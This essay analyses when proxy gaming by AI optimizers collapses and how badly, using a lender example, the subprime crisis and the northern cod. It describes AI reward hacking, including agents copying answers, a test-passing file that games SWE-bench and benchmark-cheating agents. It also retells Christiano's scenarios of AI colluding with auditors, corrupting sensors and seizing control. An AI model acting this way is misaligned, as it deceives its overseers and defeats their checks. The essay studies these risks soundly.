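# How the speed, scale and correlation of AI optimization affect when proxy gaming collapses and how badly

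## Proxies, hidden damage and collapse

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, governments use GDP for welfare, and universities use citations for research quality. AI developers rely heavily on proxies because they train a system by giving it a number to raise, and nobody knows how to express "helpful" or "safe" as a number. Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. It does not require bad intent, because a process that tries many options and keeps whatever scores best will game a proxy whenever gaming scores best.

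Sometimes people quickly notice that optimizing a proxy is harming the goal. In other cases the proxy keeps rising for years while the goal suffers, and the first clear sign is a failure so large that it is obvious despite the rising proxy. AI systems can optimize faster than people, make far more decisions, and resemble one another more closely. Each of these differences could affect when such a failure happens and how much harm it does.

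One case will carry the vocabulary. Suppose a lender makes three-year loans and hands the approvals to an automated system. The lender wants loans that borrowers repay in full, but that takes three years to observe, which is too long to wait before adjusting the system. So the lender rewards the system for every loan it approves that is still up to date after twelve months. The horizon is realistic: Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026), in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, label borrowers at the Danish lender Nykredit by whether they default within the next 12 months, in line with banking regulation. (Their model monitors people who already have loans. It does not steer approvals.)

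At first the system improves as the lender hoped, by turning away people who cannot pay. Then it finds a type of loan with tiny payments in the first two years and large ones in the third. Almost anyone can keep up with the payments for the first twelve months, so the system approves more of these loans. The first-year success rate stays at 97 percent, but the share of new loans that borrowers will eventually repay drops to 87 percent. The divergence is this ten-point gap between the proxy, first-year success, and the goal, eventual repayment.

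### Goodhart's law, weak and strong

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two outcomes that this wording covers. In the weak form, optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, while in the strong form it does harm.

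In this model, the measured score is M = G + ξ, where G is an option's true value and ξ is the discrepancy, meaning everything that moves the score without moving the value. Optimizing means keeping only the options with the highest M. A high M can come from a high G or a high ξ, and which dominates among the top scores depends on how common extreme values of each are. When G has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the average G of the selected options climbs and then levels off as selection gets stricter, which is the weak form. When the discrepancy follows a power law, whose extremes are much more frequent, average G climbs, peaks and then sinks back to its level without selection.

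If the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions, there may be little to worry about. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the top options while the goal keeps improving. They call this case benign. A proxy can therefore stop being informative without doing damage.

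Both forms could appear at the lender. If the system raises its score by a last tenth of a percent by favoring borrowers whose payday falls just before the due date, three-year repayment does not change and the effort is wasted. The loans with low early payments are the strong form. With these loans, an easy first year also raises the score most for the people least able to pay later, an effect that the simplest version of the model leaves out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is most extreme among the worst options, selecting on the measure can push the goal down without limit.

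Even a proxy that correlates strongly with the goal can fail under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the discrepancy between proxy and goal is heavy-tailed, a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting no less than roughly the top half of the options. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Limited resources are a second cause of the same problem. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every good uses up limited resources and the proxy counts only some of the goods. Optimization pushes whatever the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level, because any that remained could still be traded for more of what the proxy counts. Suppose two goods, x and y, are worth x + y together, neither can fall below 0, and 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20. Optimizing x alone leads to about 4.25 of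 x and none of y, for a total of about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4. The harm therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected good can fall.

The pattern also appears in AI training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized systems harder and harder against a learned model of human preferences, and the proxy score kept rising while the "true" score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the "true" score came from a fixed model standing in for human judgment, so applying the result to deployed systems takes some inference. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), gaming in today's large models more often shows up as skill at looking good to human or automated evaluators than as total failure at the task, which is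 rare.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes the caveat that stronger optimization does not always hurt the target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that some proxy can beat present performance if the system's capabilities are constrained enough, but also that optimizing a proxy leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe unless the proxy is astronomically detailed. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization will start to hurt the target. Neth stresses that the resource argument concerns the long run and implies nothing about rates without further assumptions.

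### Discovery, correction and collapse

When people say a proxy "failed" on a particular day, as they often do, they could mean any of at least three events. Some arithmetic on the lender example shows how far apart in time these events can be.

The lender makes 1,000 loans a month and holds a reserve of $3 million. Starting in month 0, the system includes 100 extra bad loans in each monthly batch. Each bad loan fails thirty months after approval and costs the lender $5,000, so each batch carries a hidden loss of $500,000. The first batch's losses appear in month 30, and another batch's losses follow each month. The reserve covers the first six batches, and the seventh bankrupts the lender in month 36.

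The bankruptcy is the collapse, a failure of the underlying outcome too large for the proxy to hide. The collapse lag, counted from the start of the gaming, is 36 months. The reserve is a buffer, something that lets an outcome worsen for a time without visible failure. The buffer here is money, but it can also be stock, slack or public trust. Severity is the harm the collapse does. Here it includes $18 million of losses from the 36 batches made by then, of which $14.5 million has yet to arrive. It also includes how many other lenders fail together with this one and how far anyone can undo the harm. For a borrower, losing a house is harder to undo than losing a bank.

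Suppose an analyst reads some loan files in month 10 and discovers what the system is doing, which makes the detection lag ten months. Correction comes in month 14, when a new approval rule takes effect after managers have argued and engineers have retrained the system. By then the lender has issued 14 bad batches, which will lose $7 million. Correction cuts the losses by more than half, but the lender still goes bankrupt in month 36, just as it would have without it. To prevent the collapse, the lender would have had to stop before the seventh batch, two years before the first of these borrowers missed a payment. If it had stopped only when the first loans failed, in month 30, it would already have issued loans that would lose $15 million.

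The detection lag can also be longer than the collapse lag. A lender that goes bankrupt during a recession may blame the recession, and people may discover the gaming only years later or never. Neth makes the general point that even someone who can tell that things are getting worse still has to work out why, and that the effects of optimizing a proxy may come late.

The American subprime mortgage market followed much the same course with little or no AI. *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Demyanyk and Van Hemert, 2008) studied about half of all US subprime loans made between 2001 and 2007. Adjusted for borrower characteristics and economic conditions, loan quality fell every year, while borrowers' average credit score rose by about 20 points between 2001 and 2005. Rising house prices were the buffer that masked the risk. When Demyanyk and Van Hemert reran their analysis with data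 only up to the end of 2005, the decline was already visible, so a fairly simple statistical exercise could have found it well before the crisis. The firms that packaged the loans into securities seem to have partly recognized the problem years before any correction. They charged more and more for loans that were large relative to the value of the house, which suggests they knew these had become riskier. Yet subprime lending in the data grew from $57 billion in 2001 to $375 billion in 2006.

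Falling house prices did much of the damage on their own, but Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) also found something close to gaming in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. Lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, who could see a borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio but not what a loan officer might learn in an interview, so lenders had less reason to collect that information. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000. It underpredicted defaults on later loans, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their loans. About half of the error remained after they updated the model over time and allowed for house prices.

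### Speed, scale and correlation

"More AI" can mean several things for the lender, and they need not come together.

Speed is the number of optimization steps per day. Suppose the system adjusts its approval rule every night instead of once a month. The lender still makes 1,000 loans a month and no other lender uses the system, but the system now takes weeks instead of years to arrive at loans with low early payments. Speed differs from the total amount of optimization, since a fast system that runs for a week may take no more steps than a slow one takes in a year. El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure optimization by how small a fraction of the options survives selection, which doesn't depend on how long the selection takes.

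Scale is the number of decisions or deployments. Suppose the lender still adjusts its rule monthly but grows to 50,000 loans a month. The rule is no worse and drifts no faster, but each month of gaming puts fifty times as many bad loans on the books. Neth makes a similar distinction, in which heavy optimization makes a proxy more likely to fail and wide deployment makes the failure more harmful.

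Correlation is the tendency of different systems to make the same errors or take the same actions at the same time. Suppose fifty lenders each make 1,000 loans a month and adjust their systems monthly. If each builds its own system, one may start offering low early payments, another may be too generous to seasonal workers, and many may do nothing wrong. If all fifty rent the same model, they share one flaw, even though the number of loans and the pace of adjustment are the same. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which many firms rely on the same open-source components or data, an unknown error leads them all to misprice credit, and losses later surface at several important firms. The scenario was mainly a warning about the future. In April 2025 the Bank judged the use of AI in credit risk management to be in its infancy overall, although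 some firms already used it to score and price loans.

Fifty lenders with a common flaw may fail at different times, because their loans may come due in different months and their reserves may differ. They would fail together only if they faced a common trigger, such as a sudden rise in interest rates, or were so tightly coupled that one failure spread to the next lender before anyone could step in. In practice, speed, scale and correlation often increase together, since many users of a popular model rely on the same system. That makes it hard to tell from real cases which of the three caused the damage.

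### Three clocks

Whether faster optimization shortens a lag depends on whether the lag is measured in calendar time, in optimization steps, or against the time people need to respond. The last measure probably matters most for preventing harm. At the lender, that response time was the four months between the analyst's discovery and the new rule.

In the story, the system needs twelve adjustments to go from a few loans with low early payments to a large number of them, and a bad loan takes thirty months to fail.

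| Clock | Twelve adjustments, made monthly | Twelve adjustments, made daily | Loan failing, monthly adjustments | Loan failing, daily adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 12 months | 12 days | 30 months | 30 months |
| Optimization steps | 12 | 12 | 30 | about 900 |
| Response times of four months | 3 | about 0.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

When adjustments become daily instead of monthly, the gaming spreads in the same number of steps but in much less calendar time, far too little for anybody to respond while it is still spreading. The loans take just as long to fail, because borrowers still pay monthly. That delay now spans thirty times as many steps, so the system can do much more gaming before the first loan failure provides any correction. A claim that speed "brings the collapse forward" can therefore be true in calendar time but false in steps, or the reverse, depending on how much of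 the lag comes from the optimization and how much from the world it acts on.

One view is that faster, larger and more similar AI systems use up a proxy's usefulness sooner and more visibly, so the collapse comes early, while it is still small enough to survive and learn from. The opposing view, shaped in part by the AI researcher Paul Christiano's stories of AI failure, is that the same properties let damage build up in many systems at once while the measurements still look good, leading to one larger collapse that people may be unable to reverse.

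## The case that faster optimization exposes gaming sooner

The hopeful view combines five claims. A fast optimizer finds crude exploits early, and crude exploits are easy to see. It uses up the buffer sooner, so fewer people depend on the system when it fails. Every extra deployment is another chance for a visible mishap. If all the deployments share a flaw, one discovery lets people fix them all. AI can also check for gaming, so oversight can speed up too. If all five hold, a bad proxy fails early and in public, while the damage is still survivable. Several people have argued for parts of this view, but apparently nobody has argued for all of it.

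### Crude exploits and subtle ones

Coding agents provide the clearest support for the idea that crude exploits come first. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt automatically and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), models that were supposed to write code looked up the finished version in the project's history or copied it from another folder. Anyone reading the logs could see this, and the developers removed the leaked answers.

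An older precedent comes from the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig struck vinegar off the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up on the computer's diets. People have arguably treated most new optimization methods this way, trying them on everything and quickly dropping the uses that gave silly answers.

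But Dantzig could check the menu before anyone ate from it, whereas a system that acts on its own skips that step. Unlike the simplex algorithm, a language model also has plenty of information about what people consider a meal, so a bad menu from one would probably look normal and be harder to notice.

People know what looks plausible, so their gaming can last much longer. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and which influences officers' promotions. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real drop was about 40 percent.

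In the comments on Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the researcher Carl Shulman asked about AI systems that tamper with the cameras people use to judge them. Christiano answered that most plausible routes to corrupted sensors pass through stages with hints of corruption. A weaker AI could recognize these hints, and training would then penalize the behavior. He expected this to break down eventually, but "quite late". This is only partly reassuring, because Christiano was explaining why he expects people to avoid the most overt failures. In the failures he considers more likely, the videos still look fine after things have gone badly wrong.

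The same worry applies to any training that punishes the exploits people notice, because it may leave unnoticed exploits in place. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, developers cannot rely on simple anomaly detectors to catch gaming that has adapted to the evaluator.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of these, they took real rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model saw the rules and the scoring system and learned to write strategies that scored higher, without being told to look for loopholes. It rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. In a setting that rewarded cheap air travel, one strategy was to book a connecting flight and skip the last leg, taking only hand luggage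 and leaving frequent-flyer accounts off the booking.

After each round, the simulation added a rule against every loophole that had succeeded. Liu and colleagues ran five of the settings for 100 rounds instead of the usual 10. In most of them the best scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Later strategies often kept the old trick while sounding more compliant with the new rule. Someone who watched only for suspiciously high scores would have thought the problem was fading. Multiplying the penalties by twenty delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. A language model stood in for society in these experiments, and Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of real harm.

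Subtler exploits do not always replace crude ones. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called BenchJack that looks for ways to cheat on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. On four benchmarks with relatively sound designs, up to three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent, and to zero on two of them. On other benchmarks, which ran the tested agent and the scoring program in the same process, patches stopped the original cheat, but BenchJack soon found another.

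So a lot depends on whether people can fix the cause. If the lender banned tiny first-year payments, its system might switch to loans with a payment holiday. Rewarding repayment over the full three years would remove the cause, but the lender chose the proxy to avoid waiting that long.

Detectable gaming may not come early, either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when gaming becomes dominant in the training of coding models. The timing varied substantially between training recipes, and even between repeated runs of the same recipe. The initial rate of gaming was not enough to predict it. A developer whose training run looks clean may have a good setup, or may have stopped too soon to see the problem.

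### Less time to become dependent

A system that fails after three months has had less time to become indispensable than one that fails after three years. But faster optimization would make little difference for the lender with the $3 million reserve.

If the lender's system adjusts daily, it reaches 100 bad loans a month almost at once, and the lender goes bankrupt in month 36, as before. If the system adjusts monthly, the number of bad loans rises by about eight with each monthly batch and reaches 100 in the twelfth, and the lender goes bankrupt in month 41. Optimizing thirty times faster therefore brings the bankruptcy forward by only five months. Total losses are about $18 million in both cases, because most of the bad loans are made during the thirty months before the first one fails.

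Faster optimization exposes gaming sooner by a larger margin when the harm shows quickly. Suppose a customer-service bot learns to earn high ratings by promising refunds that the company never agreed to. Customers will claim the refunds within days, so most of the delay before exposure is the time the bot takes to learn the trick. Faster learning would bring exposure forward by almost all the time it saved.

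Dependence also grows with adoption, which has its own pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the decision to adopt them, and their spread through society. An optimizer that uses up a proxy in half the time halves the dependence only if people adopt it no faster than before. They may well adopt it faster, since its scores improve sooner and nobody can yet see what is wrong with those scores.

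Clarke describes how dependence on AI could be hard to reverse. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would probably close many of the schools that train people for those jobs. People who then discovered the problem might have nobody to replace the systems with. An early failure would be valuable if it came while those schools were still open.

But speed also shortens the time available to respond. Clarke thinks people would have been more likely to act together on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. With AI, he suggests that people may ignore the warnings if change is too slow, but that the first warning may be the catastrophe itself if change is too fast. He is very uncertain which risk is greater but leans towards thinking faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even after something has alarmed them.

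### Many chances to notice, one fix

If fifty lenders each have an independent 2 percent chance per month of a mishap that outsiders notice, the chance that at least one of them has such a mishap in a given month is about 64 percent. A single lender would need about four years to reach the same odds. But someone still has to recognize what the mishap means, and a borrower who complains about a jump in payments may look like any other unhappy customer.

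AI companies use a similar argument to justify releasing models step by step. OpenAI wrote in an early statement that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, made this a principle called iterative deployment. It argues that if AI progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

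OpenAI gave an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task instead of judging each action separately, then restored limited access. This is good evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss, but much weaker evidence that *wide* use does so safely, since OpenAI credits a small, closely monitored deployment.

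Several critics of the 2025 statement questioned how far such lessons carry over (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, but that some new systems may differ a lot from the last. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought the company was setting a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before people acted. The lender would have had that evidence in month 30. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

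The writer Nicholas Decker goes further than OpenAI in a passage quoted in *Nicholas Decker in Hell*. He argues that engineers don't need a crash to improve a design, because they test it, build in redundancy and watch for deviations. He expects them to do the same with AI, so alignment should happen by default. *Nicholas Decker in Hell* responds by asking whether this method would work on Decker if he were a slave to demons, most of them less intelligent than he is. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* accepts that people can probably fix the problems they can see, so the worrying cases are those where this process breaks down. The two sides disagree mostly about how common those cases will be.

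Once someone finds a flaw, similarity between systems can make it easier to fix. If all fifty lenders rent one model, its vendor can correct every approval rule with a single update, whereas separately built systems would each need their own repair, even if they all had the same flaw.

Wang and colleagues found that stopping an exploit throughout a benchmark is easier than removing the weakness behind it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, an agent could add a nine-line file that made every test report success. One weakness exposed the whole benchmark, so one patch could stop that trick everywhere. Across the ten benchmarks they audited, patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when they attacked the patched benchmarks again with BenchJack, the share of tasks open to cheating had fallen by more than half on only four of them.

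An update also can't undo what the systems have already done. The fifty lenders would still hold their bad loans, and the borrowers would still owe the large third-year payments. A separate question is whether a flaw is easier to discover when systems are similar, or is hidden in the same way in all of them.

### Checking at machine speed

If AI speeds up gaming but people check by hand, oversight will fall behind. Shulman and the AI researcher Rohin Shah, both commenting on Christiano's essay, expected AI to help with oversight too. Shulman called intermediate scenarios, in which people have partly lost control, unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse most damage of the kind done by systems that maximize clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse such damage, he expected a slide to near-total loss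 of control. Shah thought the gradual failure in Christiano's story assumed that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, whereas people could plausibly use AI to strengthen it.

The commenter SoerenMind objected to Shulman that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. The most plausible way around this is for the systems to produce solutions that people can check, but in that case supervising AI would have been relatively easy all along.

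The automated checker BenchJack found 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a checking agent, run on the developers' own training tasks, found many exploits that they had not seen during training and that their cleanup procedures did not cover. Because both tools look for weaknesses directly, people can fix an exploit before any model in training has found it.

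Quick checking could save the lender from bankruptcy. Suppose an automated checker detects the low early payments in month 1, and the new approval rule still takes four months to introduce. The lender will have made five bad batches of loans by then, which will cost it $2.5 million, and its reserve covers the loss. This is a stronger argument for speed than the one about the buffer, because the checker finds the problem sooner, without waiting for any loan to fail.

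But the checker must be able to detect the problem. When Liu and colleagues asked their model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent of them. It reliably flagged strategies that openly mentioned legal or ethical issues, but it systematically missed problems involving ambiguous procedures or interactions between institutions. A different checker might do better, but only if it misses different problems. Wang and colleagues used the same coding agent, Claude Code, to attack and repair the benchmarks, so the two benchmarks that reached zero were shown to be safe only from exploits that this agent could find.

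Checkers also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an AI attacker tried to write wrong solutions that would still pass a task's tests. When it could not see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 supposed exploits (31 percent) were correct answers. Showing it the reference cut that share to 4 percent. Coding tasks often come with a reference solution, but the lender has nothing comparable until the third year.

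### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against the hopeful view would be that people take just as long, or longer, to discover gaming in faster systems. It would also count against this view if exploits found late in a system's use were usually both subtler and more harmful than those found early, since that would suggest that early fixes had mainly made the gaming harder to detect.

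Other observations would undermine particular claims. Investigators might find that a shared flaw had caused small mishaps at many companies for months without anyone connecting them. Human auditors, or checkers built on unrelated models, might keep finding gaming that the usual automated checks had missed. Large failures might happen without smaller ones before them, or happen early but when people already could not manage without the system.

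A long list of crude exploits that developers caught early would not prove that faster optimization exposes gaming sooner, because the list leaves out the exploits nobody has caught. People usually learn how long those lasted only after something has gone wrong.

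## The case that damage builds up to one larger collapse

The hopeful view relies on people seeing failures and fixing them. Those who hold the opposing view agree that people will fix many failures, but worry about what remains once the visible ones are gone. Their argument draws mainly on two stories by Christiano, from 2019 and 2021. Christiano was asking how AI could lead to catastrophe, not how speed or similarity affects its timing, so the general argument about timing has to be inferred from the stories.

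### Two kinds of failure

The first of the 2019 essay's two parts is about proxies. An AI system can learn how to persuade people to vote for a candidate by trying thousands of approaches and keeping whatever works, but it can't use trial and error to find out whether that vote will help create the kind of society they want. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, police forces might start by reducing complaints and end up suppressing them. For a while, people notice such problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst behavior. Eventually these fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave them to trial and error too, optimizing for some other measurable goal.

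The scenario in this part of the essay need not end in a collapse. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while. The divergence would keep growing, and no single failure would force anyone to confront it.

The collapse comes in the second part. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Some of these systems fail early, such as an automated company that runs off with the money. People understand the danger in general but can't tell how large it is, so they may wait for a clear warning before adopting an expensive solution. If they are good at stopping small failures, Christiano writes, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

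Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then makes a few systems fail, which creates unfamiliar conditions that make others fail too. This collapse combines a shared flaw, a shared trigger and tight coupling.

In this second part, the systems behave well until people can no longer recover. A system that only games a proxy has no such plan. Someone who doubts that AI systems will seek influence can still worry about the failure described in the essay's first part, but needs another reason to expect one large collapse.

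### A society that fixes every problem it can see

In a longer story from 2021, Christiano tries to provide that reason. The AI systems in it optimize only for how things look to the people who judge them. They run factories and investment firms and design weapons, and the economy booms. People can no longer judge a factory design by studying it, so they judge by results: the products sell, savings grow, and cities stay safe in war games.

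The first failures are crude. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that its revenue doesn't support. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

People fix all three. An adviser now receives a large penalty if anyone later discovers a fraud, corrected audits replace the original figures, and satellites check what the city reports. The systems learn to produce results that look good today and won't look suspicious next year. This is an improvement, because frauds that people would discover within a year no longer benefit the systems.

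The repairs become more ambitious. People audit the auditors and back up each camera with a hundred others. When drones begin to steal and kidnap, new rules make attacks traceable to whoever is responsible, and cities become safe again. Few people understand how the rules work, but the deaths have visibly stopped. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

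Then the watchdogs stop being useful. At first they can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warning. But a system trained to find alarming stories will always find some, and people gradually lose the ability to tell which are true. AI auditors are no help, because each kind gives the same answer whatever the facts are. One kind reports no problem, while a more skeptical kind always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

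By now machines have built most of the sensors and communications. The systems avoid any disaster that cameras would record, because it would also show up in the forecasts. The only failure left is one that disables the reporting itself. In that failure, machines seize the sensors and data centers, replace the training data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano thought the story would be much scarier if AI progress were much faster, and significantly less scary if it were much slower, mostly because people would have more time to solve these problems. In his story, people improve their sensors by thinking of new ways things could go wrong, which is slow. In terms of the three clocks, faster AI progress leaves fewer human response times before the breakdown. Extreme speed could also reduce scale. According to the 2019 essay, if progress is fast enough,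 things may go wrong before AI spreads widely, and the same problems may play out inside one laboratory.

A story is weak evidence that something will happen, and added detail makes it more vivid but less probable. If a collapse requires five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a 17 percent chance. Christiano wrote in his 2019 essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, and in comments on that essay he gave avoiding catastrophe as his median outcome. His 2021 story assumes that alignment is harder than he expects and that society handles AI more competently than he expects.

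The damage in Christiano's story stays hidden because people are so diligent about fixing the problems they can see. He suspected that a less competent society would be a complete mess much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud and stealing.

### Why repairs leave the slow failures

A general mechanism seems to underlie the 2021 story, although Christiano does not state it as a rule. People fix the failures they notice, and they tend to notice failures that appear quickly first. Each round of repairs therefore leaves behind failures that take longer to appear, on average.

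This can be harmless. Suppose a system has ten flaws, eight that would show within a year and two that would take ten years. If people fix the eight, both remaining flaws will take ten years to show, but the system is safer than before. The danger is that people may take the years without failures as proof of safety and let the system do more.

The damage is worse if the optimizer responds to each repair by finding another way to game the proxy. Suppose the lender first rewarded its system for loans still up to date after two months, and the system found 100 bad loans a month that fail in month three. At $5,000 each, the lender would have $1.5 million of hidden losses when the first loans failed. If it stopped at once, its $3 million reserve would cover them. Now suppose it instead extends the test to twelve months, and the system switches to 100 loans a month that fail after thirty months.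 By the time the first of those fail, the hidden losses are $15 million. That is five times the reserve, so the lender goes bankrupt even though the longer test is a better proxy.

One objection is that repairs can also remove the cause of the damage. If loans that look fine for a year and then fail are rare, the system might find only five a month. The hidden losses would then be $750,000 when the first ones failed, half as much as under the old test. But because the lag is now ten times as long, the repair reduces hidden losses only if it cuts the number of bad loans made each month by more than 90%. A smaller cut would leave larger hidden losses than before, even if the repair made gaming harder.

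The experiments on AI systems had mixed results. Liu and colleagues' model kept finding loopholes despite repairs, while repairs stopped Wang and colleagues' agent from finding them on two benchmarks. The argument depends on the surviving exploits taking longer to cause visible harm, and neither experiment measured whether they do.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) describes a hypothetical AI system that wrecks the server it runs on and gets a low reward for it. The system could learn to avoid such behavior or to make sure that nobody ever finds out. Christiano found it very unclear which lesson training would teach. Either would prevent the low reward, so a clean record would not show which one the system had learned. He also did not expect misbehavior to grow steadily from small to large, because a system that understands how people respond to half measures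 will stop trying them.

He called this a risk of "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct". He said that if AI systems ever did something truly terrible, people would be tempted to train them not to do it again, and he hoped they would resist. This suggests keeping some ways of detecting misbehavior out of training, so that developers can still use them to measure how common it is. The drawback is that developers would have to leave some known failures uncorrected in the systems they were measuring.

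Christiano put the probability of the outcomes he described in his talk at tens of percent. He also thought that if the problems were real, experiments would probably show them clearly in advance. That favors the hopeful view, because an experiment can reveal a slow failure without anyone having to wait for it.

### From hidden failures to one collapse

Long lags don't make failures happen together. If fifty lenders had fifty different slow flaws, they would probably fail in different years, and each failure would be a warning to the rest. Christiano likewise thinks that one misbehaving AI system would not generally be a problem in a world full of them, because others would oppose it or alert people. He worries about all the most capable systems having the same flaw. If they want control, each has reason to behave while the others do, and to stop once enough of the others have. A war or a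 few visible defections could tip them from behaving to misbehaving.

Defense in depth is the strategy of using several redundant safeguards because none is reliable alone. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this helps only if the safeguards fail on different problems. Three checks that each miss 10 percent of problems will together miss 0.1 percent if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they all miss the same problems.

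Repairs can push a set of checks towards the second case. Once people have fixed every problem that any of the three checks caught, only the problems that all three miss are left. New problems may be different and easier to catch. But if an optimizer has been searching for whatever gets past all three checks, the 0.1 percent figure no longer applies to what it finds. Researchers can measure how much the errors of today's models overlap, but that is a separate question.

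### The northern cod

Fisheries scientists can't count every fish, so they often use catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling, as a proxy for the size of a stock. Rose and Kulka reported in 1999 that this figure had risen off Newfoundland and Labrador while the northern cod declined. Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992.

Catch rates can rise in a shrinking stock if the remaining fish crowd together. Suppose ten fishing grounds hold 100 tonnes of cod each, and a boat catches a tenth of the fish on its ground, or 10 tonnes. Later only 300 tonnes remain, split evenly between two grounds. A boat that finds one of those grounds catches 15 tonnes, 50 percent more than before, even though the stock has fallen by 70 percent.

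Other measurements did not necessarily reveal the decline. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* reports that in the south, acoustic and trawl survey readings rose along with the fishery's own figures while the stock declined. It attributes the crowding to a changing climate, changes in capelin (a small fish that cod eat) and the long-term effects of fishing on cod behavior. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* instead identifies excessive fishing as the only cause, and finds no southward shift in where the cod lived.

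Its survey data still show how the largest catches could mislead. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of research tows that brought up more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent, then fell to zero. Over the same years, the share with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 percent to 2 percent. Someone who looked only for dense shoals would have seen little change until the end of a decade-long decline.

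Inshore fishers also reported that their catch rates fell by 40 percent with traps and 75 percent with gillnets over the twelve years before the closure, according to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*. This happened even though they were fishing harder, with smaller meshes and larger traps. Their catch rates may have been a better warning than the trawlers' because traps and gillnets stay in place, whereas trawlers can follow the fish.

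The cod case supports the claim that a proxy can hide a loss until shortly before the collapse. It doesn't test the claim about repairs, because earlier fixes to the measure didn't cause the collapse. The case also suggests how stronger optimization could make a collapse come sooner and with less warning. A fleet that is better at finding fish uses up the stock sooner, and it finds the last dense shoals more reliably, which keeps the catch rate high.

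### Preventing small blackouts

Simulated power grids are a closer test of what repairs do. In the early 2000s, Carreras and colleagues modeled a grid in which demand slowly grows. An overloaded line may fail, which shifts its load to other lines that may then fail too. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved. Growing demand and repeated upgrades keep the grid close to its limits.

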